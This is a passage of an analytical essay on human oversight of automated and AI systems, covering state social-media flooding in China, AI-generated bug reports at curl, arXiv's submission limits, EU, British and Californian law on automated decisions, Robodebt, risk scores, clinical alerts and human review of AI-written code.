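
Independent flags can catch individual errors as well as reveal a weakness in the first flag. Suppose a second program flags another 500 cases for different reasons and finds 60% of the errors the first one missed. The staff would then see 24 of those 40 errors, but would have up to 500 more cases to review. As with the two filters in Simon's office, the gain would be much smaller if both programs tended to miss the same cases.

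A second flag is safest when it can add cases for review but can't remove any. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if the radiologists had not flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. It saves less work than MASAI's method, but radiologists still read every mammogram, even when the AI's score is wrong.

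The second look can also use a different kind of evidence. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which invited women whose mammograms had looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly selected some of those who agreed to take part for an MRI scan, which can show a tumour that wasn't visible on the mammogram.

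AI agents' logs often already contain evidence that an independent check could use to flag errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They conclude that a separate judge reading this unused evidence could have caught most of the errors. However, an AI model did the classification, and nobody tested such a judge. The study also covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often the judge would wrongly flag successful ones, and each false alarm would take a reviewer's time away from other cases.

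## Records of deliberate flooding and of overloaded gatekeepers

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of e-mails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. Government workers had been posting on social media as if they were ordinary citizens, then sending the office copies of their posts to claim credit. The e-mails are the strongest evidence so far that a state floods social media as well as censoring it.

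King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, collected 43,757 social media posts written for the government. People in China call the writers the "50-cent party", after a rumour about what they earn per post, but King and colleagues found no sign of such payments. More than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, contributed nearly all of the posts.

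In a random sample of 200 of these writers' posts, King and colleagues found none that argued with anyone or taunted foreign countries, although journalists and most scholars had thought that the writers argued with the government's critics. They estimate that about 80% of all the posts were *cheerleading*, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes. Social media users were apparently looking for the wrong kind of post when they accused people of belonging to the 50-cent party, since 65% of the accused people's posts were arguments or taunts.

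The posts came in bursts, often around events that might bring crowds onto the streets. After riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the office circulated three popular posts about them at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported hundreds of new posts on subjects like local economic development.

### From one district to 448 million posts

The workers might have sent in only the posts their superiors would like, so King and colleagues downloaded everything they could find from 498 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, that were named in the e-mails. In this sample, cheerleading fell to 51% of the posts, but argument still made up only 6%.

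They then looked for similar accounts in 100 other randomly chosen counties. They picked accounts that had commented on or forwarded the county government's posts and had no more than ten followers. Cheerleading made up 64% of these accounts' posts.

To check whether they had correctly identified government writers, the researchers posed as ordinary citizens and privately asked a sample of account holders whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected writers said yes, compared with 57% of the known writers from Zhanggong and 19% of people whose accounts showed neither sign. Only 6.5% of those asked replied, but the similarity between the first two figures is good evidence that most of the suspects were government writers.

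The national estimate takes four steps:

1. The e-mails contained 30,215 posts from a single year. They named 202 of the accounts with few followers, but the district had at least 1,031. Scaling up gives 30,215 × 1,031 / 202 ≈ 154,000 posts.
2. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, so this is 0.53 posts per user.
3. At the same rate, the surrounding province of Jiangxi would produce 10.65 million posts.
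4. Dividing by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.73 posts per user. Multiplying by China's 618 million users gives 448 million posts a year.

The rate rises from 0.53 to 0.73 because the calculation uses two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million in step 3 and 14.68 million in step 4. Applying the Zhanggong rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million. Both figures assume that one district with an unusually rich revolutionary history is typical of China, so the true number could be well outside this range.

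Even 448 million posts would be a small share of what people in China write. About 53% of them appeared on government websites. The other 212 million were spread among some 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or about one in 380. (King and colleagues give one in 178, but this seems to include the posts on government websites.) So few posts can hardly drown out everything else. If the tactic works, this is probably because the posts arrive together, at the right moment and in places where people are discussing the event.

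### What the leak cannot show

King and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the posts distracted anyone. They infer the posts' purpose from their timing, and they consider the possibility that unmotivated officials were just doing routine propaganda work. Such officials might choose patriotic slogans because they are easy to write and unlikely to get anyone into trouble.

The same government also deletes posts that might lead to protests. If people stopped discussing a riot, the deletions could have been the reason, so the leak can't show whether flooding would work without them. A researcher could separate the effects of flooding and deletion by adding unrelated posts to some people's feeds during a crisis, leaving other feeds alone, and comparing how many people in each group still read about the crisis. She would also have to ask them afterwards what they believed, since the feed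 experiments found much larger effects on what people saw than on their opinions.

There is better evidence on *friction*, which means making information slower, more expensive or more inconvenient to reach. Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to get around, and compares it to a tax. Suppose a blocked article takes ten minutes to reach and an approved one takes five seconds. A determined reader would not notice a ban, but most people have no particular reason to spend the ten minutes. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts says that friction and flooding both redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

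The people who get round friction are therefore likely to be those with technical skill, spare time or a strong interest in the subject, but others can quickly join them. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes new users who got past the blocks to see pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to banned political websites. Roberts says people are more willing to look for censored information during a crisis or when censorship suddenly becomes visible. The blocks had evidently kept some people away from political material they would read once it was easy to reach. This is evidence that friction affects attention, but it doesn't show that flooding does.

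### Security reports that are cheap to write

Gatekeepers can also be overwhelmed when nobody is trying to hide anything from them. curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. Strangers send its maintainers reports of possible security flaws, and from 2019 the project paid over $100,000 in total for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then AI made it easy to write a report that looked convincing. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, describes one about a crash that never happened, in a function that doesn't exist.

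In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours and none identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The technology site LWN describes the milder remedies Stenberg had already tried. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little.

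At the end of January, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne, a company that handles such reports, to the code-sharing site GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) notes that far fewer reports came in afterwards. But the payments and the platform changed at the same time, so the drop doesn't show which of them had attracted the junk reports.

The maintainers found GitHub unsuitable and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The number of reports rose again, but reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes this mainly to better AI tools, because HackerOne had changed almost nothing and many other projects saw the same improvement.

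This made the maintainers' work harder. In 2025 a report arrived about every 50 hours, and by April 2026 one arrived every day, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. About 15% described real vulnerabilities and another 30% lesser bugs. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a stretch of October when curl received about ten reports a day. Each report takes hours or days to assess. If the average were half a working day, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

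Many people advise Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that the reports are usually accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real attacks. He can't even dismiss all the trivial vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the public register of software vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to list a real one, somebody else will.

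Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work, but he hopes more people will share it. He isn't very worried that someone will publish a dangerous flaw by mistake, because reporters rarely understate a flaw's severity. But attackers will learn of these flaws slightly earlier, which puts curl's users at greater risk. The project had already stopped paying rewards, including to honest researchers. Outside programmers, whether or not they use AI, may now have only two proposed changes open at a time.

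The flood of reports continues. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl one e-mail with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) points out in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had asked for the scan, and that someone else would probably have found the same flaws anyway.

Most of this comes from one maintainer's account. Stenberg also ran an informal poll, reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), in which people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. People with too many reports had more reason to answer it, so the poll can't show how common the problem is.

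### A limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers before other researchers have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. In September 2016 they received 9,869, and in September 2024 they received 20,569. By September 2026 the figure was 40,363, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had taken eight years to double and then doubled again in two.

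Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, but the totals don't show how much of it they caused. The technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports the strongest hint, which is that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Researchers in this field probably use AI more than others do, but the field has also been growing fast.

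arXiv responded in three stages. In October 2025, it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the change). It had been receiving reviews that were "little more than annotated bibliographies", in a phrase 404 Media quotes. In May 2026, it threatened to ban authors for a year if they left clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will take them, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month, in any field.

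The limit is easy to enforce because no moderator has to judge whether a paper is good. But it restricts a careful author with three finished papers as much as someone who generated three in an afternoon. Rejected papers count too, so a beginner who misunderstands the rules twice has to wait until the next month. If arXiv counts only the person who submits, a team of five can post ten papers a month by taking turns, while a researcher who works alone can post two.

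The peer-review rule passes the checking on to journals and conferences, whose reviewers also have limited time. How much the rule hinders authors depends on where else they can share their work. The Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford authors that they could publish such papers there immediately. That offer doesn't cover independent scholars, who may have to wait for a journal's decision before many readers can find their papers.

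### Whether the gatekeepers gained power

These cases support part of Harari's claim that power lies in knowing what to ignore. When arXiv changed one rule, it decided how soon thousands of scientists could reach its readers. Authors can post elsewhere, but they may not reach the same readers there, which gives arXiv this kind of power.

curl's experience is different. Its maintainers decide which reports count as vulnerabilities, yet strangers with AI tools increasingly determine how they spend their weekends. A filter gives power to the people who run it only if they can reject things cheaply. Stenberg could do this when most reports were obvious nonsense, but a true report takes longer to assess and he can't safely throw it away. Knowing what to ignore is little help when most of the reports deserve a reply.

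The Chinese government has a stronger position than either because it controls both the extra posts and the deletions. It also loses little when citizens waste time on slogans, whereas curl's maintainers have to read the reports themselves.

### Filtering by reputation

Gatekeepers can save time by trusting people who have done good work before. Stenberg suspects that curl will eventually need to consider reporters' past behavior, and arXiv already requires first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established researcher.

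Suppose a project gets 1,000 reports a year. Known reporters send 200, half of which are right, and newcomers send 800, a tenth of which are right. If the maintainers read only the reports from people they know, they save 80% of the work and find 100 real problems, but miss another 80, or 44% of the total. The newcomers who found those 80 can't earn a reputation because nobody reads their reports.

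Banning only the people who send rubbish would be fairer, but it fails when they can return under new names. A project then has to be wary of every newcomer, including honest ones. Charging a small deposit that good reporters get back would discourage rubbish, though it would also put off people with little money.

The maintainers could instead read some newcomers' reports, chosen at random. If they read 100 of the 800, they would find about ten of the missed problems and could add the people who reported them to the list they trust. They would then be reading 300 reports instead of 200, and most of the extra reports would be wrong. About 70 real problems would also go unread in the first year, so a project that must not miss any would still need more people.

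## Legal duties of oversight, and the record in public services, courts and clinics

arXiv could decide for itself how many papers its moderators would read. Public agencies, employers and hospitals have less freedom, because several laws require a person to take part in decisions that software helps to make.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists what the overseer must be able to do.

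The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and monitor it well enough to notice problems. She must stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. She must be free to disregard or reverse any output, or to decide not to use the system in a particular case. She must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

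These duties cover most of the power and understanding a supervisor needs. But Article 14 doesn't cover caseload, so she could have every ability it lists and still lack the time to read all her cases.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less protection if both people tend to make the same mistake, which is likely when they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems.

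The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. After an amendment this year, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system may have until August 2030, under a transition rule listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (2026). There is therefore no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

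### When a score is already a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

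The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

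The judges held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. Calculating such a score is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

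After this judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how far the score determines the outcome, so a company can't escape it just because somebody else signs the refusal. This test protects applicants whether the bank's staff follow the score out of laziness or because it is very accurate, but a regulator can't use it to find out which.

The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left the change out.

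### The British and Californian tests

Britain loosened its rules on automated decision-making with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

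A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make many such decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it lets the government do so later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted criteria. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that work happens before any real decision arises. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations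 apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Britain's intelligence services face a lower standard. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. On a literal reading, this is true even if nobody uses the opportunity.

California's rule is narrower but more specific about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee written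 notice afterwards. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion.

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that analyses timecards and flags a worker as chronically absent. The reviewer reads his file and sees that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss him on the basis of the flag. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where employees allege that the company's AI tools disproportionately selected for redundancy people who had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

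The law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with either other evidence or the data that the software used. In this example, if she checks only the timecards, she will find that the worker really was absent and confirm the mistake. The Act also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer may claim that the software was only one of several factors and that nobody had to corroborate its output.

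### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by computers, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In London, for example, police officers who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. None of the policies requires an agency to test beforehand whether its staff can oversee the algorithm.

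Green also argues that such rules make bad systems look acceptable. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such software deserve more blame than the detectives.

His other main example is a 2016 decision in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld a man's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

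Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, under Green's proposal. Decisions that depend on a person's circumstances would normally stay with people, and some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, might be banned. If the agency wanted a human to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that people can do so. It might first test laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the algorithm.

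### How defenders of human review can reply

Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept much of his evidence. They agree that oversight fails easily, can introduce new errors, and may in some cases be humanly impossible. But they think it can work if an organisation designs it deliberately, trains people for it and measures whether it reduces harm. Green doesn't want to let algorithms run alone either, so they disagree partly about what to assume until there is evidence. Green would presume that oversight fails unless an agency shows otherwise.

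A defender can also point out that Green's definition covers only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision. His evidence about police officers and judges therefore doesn't count against oversight by a statistician who audits a year's decisions and has the power to withdraw the system.

There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. A benefits officer who talks to a claimant may learn that the claimant's husband has just died, which was never in the data. An experiment in which the person and the algorithm see the same file can't measure the value of that conversation. Green replies in part that a right to ask for human intervention puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. These problems are a good reason to make review easier to get, but only weak evidence that it is useless.

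Green's own proposal has a drawback too. Officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and nobody requires them to be tested in an experiment first. If the algorithm would have improved decisions, people suffer while the agency gathers evidence. I still think Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency when the state can take away somebody's income or freedom, because the people affected usually can't choose a different agency.

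The record of older systems gives some idea of who is right, but most of these systems are much simpler than current AI, so the record can't show how well people would oversee a system that reasons better than they do.

### Robodebt

Staff at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate when the earnings reported by people on benefits didn't match their tax records, and could ask employers when someone had earned the money. In 2016, the government automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income evenly among 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight.

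Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she has no income. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She seems to have hidden A$13,000 and has to find old payslips to prove that she didn't.

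At its peak, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each on average. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

People could ask for a human review, and some reviews worked. In 2017, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal these decisions, but it kept using the method on everybody else until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in court.

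Having an official review every letter would have slowed the scheme but not fixed it if the official had to accept averaging as proof, because the arithmetic was correct but the rule behind it was unlawful. Someone needed to recognize what the successful appeals had in common and have the authority to stop the whole scheme.

### Judges and risk scores

Robodebt removed people from most of the work, whereas American judges who see risk scores still make the decisions and often ignore the scores. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score when deciding on pretrial release, but they could overrule the accompanying recommendation with a few words. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges released only 29% of defendants immediately without paying bail at the first decision, when following the recommendations would have released 90% this way.

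Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then studied sentencing in Virginia, where the state had introduced a risk score to keep the least risky quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders out of prison. The score influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

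This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score treated as high risk. If the aim is to predict who will reoffend, these overrides were mistakes. But many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, and the score doesn't measure blame. Whether the judges oversaw the score badly therefore depends on how much a sentence should reflect blame rather than the risk of reoffending.

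Other overrides are much harder to defend. Green cites studies in which judges often detained people against the algorithm's recommendation, and were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. The power to override an algorithm lets judges act on their biases as easily as it lets them correct its mistakes.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

The best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home.

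For a time, a technical fault fed wrong information into the calculation, so staff saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. Staff had changed their decisions in line with the tool after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

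This probably worked because the staff had heard what the caller said, could look up the family's history themselves, and knew how to do the job without a score. A person who sees only the score and a summary written by the same system would be much less likely to notice such a fault.

The study has limits. The wrong scores were not assigned at random, so they may have affected families whose cases were unusual in other ways. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they still followed some. They were also catching errors in the inputs. If the score had been calculated correctly from biased records, staff might have made the same mistake.

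Hao-Fei Cheng and others (2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This suggests that the staff were doing more than approving the score, though it doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

### Clinical alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn her that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. Heleen van der Sijs and others (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

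In a study by Karen Nanji and others (2014), clinicians overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% of the sample appropriate.

Clinicians overrode 77% of warnings about allergies and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. An administrator who saw only the override rates could not have known that the allergy warnings needed fixing and that clinicians needed to pay more attention to the kidney warnings.

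Many useless alerts can also make the useful ones easier to miss, as in the office with a thousand items a day. A doctor who has correctly dismissed nine allergy warnings in a morning may dismiss the kidney warning that follows without reading it.

### Two court rulings from 2025

People can sign a document that nobody has reviewed. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law.

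In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both draft rulings had gone out before the usual checks. Each appeared to have the approval of a federal judge, which is one of the strongest forms of human oversight.

Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors. They knew the facts and had a reason to look for mistakes, as an opponent does in a debate. A person who receives a letter about a welfare debt seldom has a lawyer to check it. Two cases can't show how often courts issue unchecked AI text, and errors that nobody notices would not appear in the record.

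### Why override rates mislead

It is tempting to judge oversight by how often people overrule the system. Green found guidance documents under which a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. But the same override rate can come from very different situations. Suppose four organisations each review 1,000 recommendations, and that overruling a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision:

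| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong recommendations overruled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Poor system, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 18 | 184 |
| Useless alerts, sound judgement | 900 | 900 | 890 | 20 |
| Useful alerts, impatient doctor | 300 | 900 | 270 | 660 |

In the first two organisations, reviewers override 2% of the recommendations, but the second ends up with 46 times as many wrong decisions as the first. In the other two, reviewers override 90%, and the results again differ greatly. The wrong decisions include both correct recommendations that reviewers overruled and incorrect ones that they accepted.

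A target for overrides would make matters worse. If the first organisation required its reviewers to overrule 5% of recommendations to prove they were paying attention, they would have to overrule 50. Only 20 recommendations are wrong, so at least 30 of the overrides would replace a correct recommendation. If a system needs frequent correction, Green advises improving it or no longer using it.

A change in the rate can still be a useful warning. If reviewers overruled 6% of recommendations last month and 1% this month, the company may have improved the system, or the reviewers may have twice as many cases, and somebody should find out which.

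### Records that would tell the cases apart

*Time per case* is the easiest thing to record, and it can show that a review was too short to be real. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

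A long review proves less, since the doctor may have left the file open while doing something else. A more useful check is whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases than on simple ones. If they spend forty seconds on every case, they may be following a routine instead of looking for problems.

*Outcomes after overrides* show whether the reviewer was right to disagree. Adrian Wong and others (2018) measured these outcomes in intensive care and found actual or potential harm from the drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. An organisation also needs outcomes for a sample of the recommendations that people *accepted*, because nearly all of a passive reviewer's mistakes are among them.

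Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can estimate this for a group of defendants by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handle similar cases, but they can't determine whether a particular override was right.

Outcomes are also hard to interpret without a record of what the reviewer knew. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a website hosted by the European Commission, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital would need to know what she saw on the screen, the confidence score and the model version. A log with only her name and the word "overridden" can show that a person was involved, but not whether she had good reasons.

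*Planting known errors in the queue* is the most direct way to measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. The fault in Allegheny County worked as an accidental test of this kind, because researchers could later compare the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. A county could run a deliberate test by giving staff closed cases, some with altered scores, and counting how many of the errors they catch. It should not put false scores on open cases, since a child might be left in danger or taken from her parents. Staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

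## Records of people supervising coding and research agents

Programmers store their code in systems that log every change, so software companies automatically keep many of the records that help judge a reviewer. This makes software the best-documented case of people supervising AI agents.

A programmer, or an agent working for one, changes a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request. The system displays the old and new lines and usually runs automatic tests. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author answers or revises the code until someone approves it. Someone can then *merge* the change, or add it to the shared code. If the change causes trouble, a programmer can *revert* it by opening another pull request that undoes it. The system logs who took each step and when, so researchers can see who approved a change, how long that took and whether anyone undid it.

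The log can't show how carefully anyone read a change. A reviewer who studies it for an hour, finds nothing wrong and approves it without comment leaves nearly the same entry as one who approves it unread.

### Twice the load at one company

He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, using logs from a company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

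These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also grew. In early 2025, people left about 11 of every 100 pull requests unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people left about 99 of those 310 unreviewed, roughly nine times as many.

Reviewers looked at about 211 of those 310 pull requests, compared with 89 before. But the number they commented on rose only from about 39 to 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, so most of the extra code got a quick approval or no human review.

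Reviewers didn't approve code more readily because an AI had written it. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, but they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a different result from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from an AI.

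### Whether the lost reviews mattered

The share of changes that engineers reverted stayed flat, which has two plausible explanations.

Some of the human review may have been redundant. Even before the increase, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and losing these approvals may do no harm if the reviewer had barely looked. Automatic tests and AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues checked what authors did in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change went in, and found that the authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

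Or the harm may be slow to appear. Somebody has to notice a defect before anyone reverts the code, and fewer people were reading it. Code that is merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble until a programmer has to change it a year later. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, when much of this code was only a few months old.

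Harm to customers can also grow while the revert rate stays flat, because it depends on the number of failures. If engineers revert 2% of changes, they revert 2 out of 100 and about 6 out of 310. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. Developers may finally have had time for old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no records of when the bugs arose.

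The company could find out by having people carefully review a random half of the changes it planned to merge without human review, then comparing the two halves a year later. It would have to count failures and the time spent on later changes as well as reverts.

### Reviews at 224 organisations

One company may be unusual, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use.

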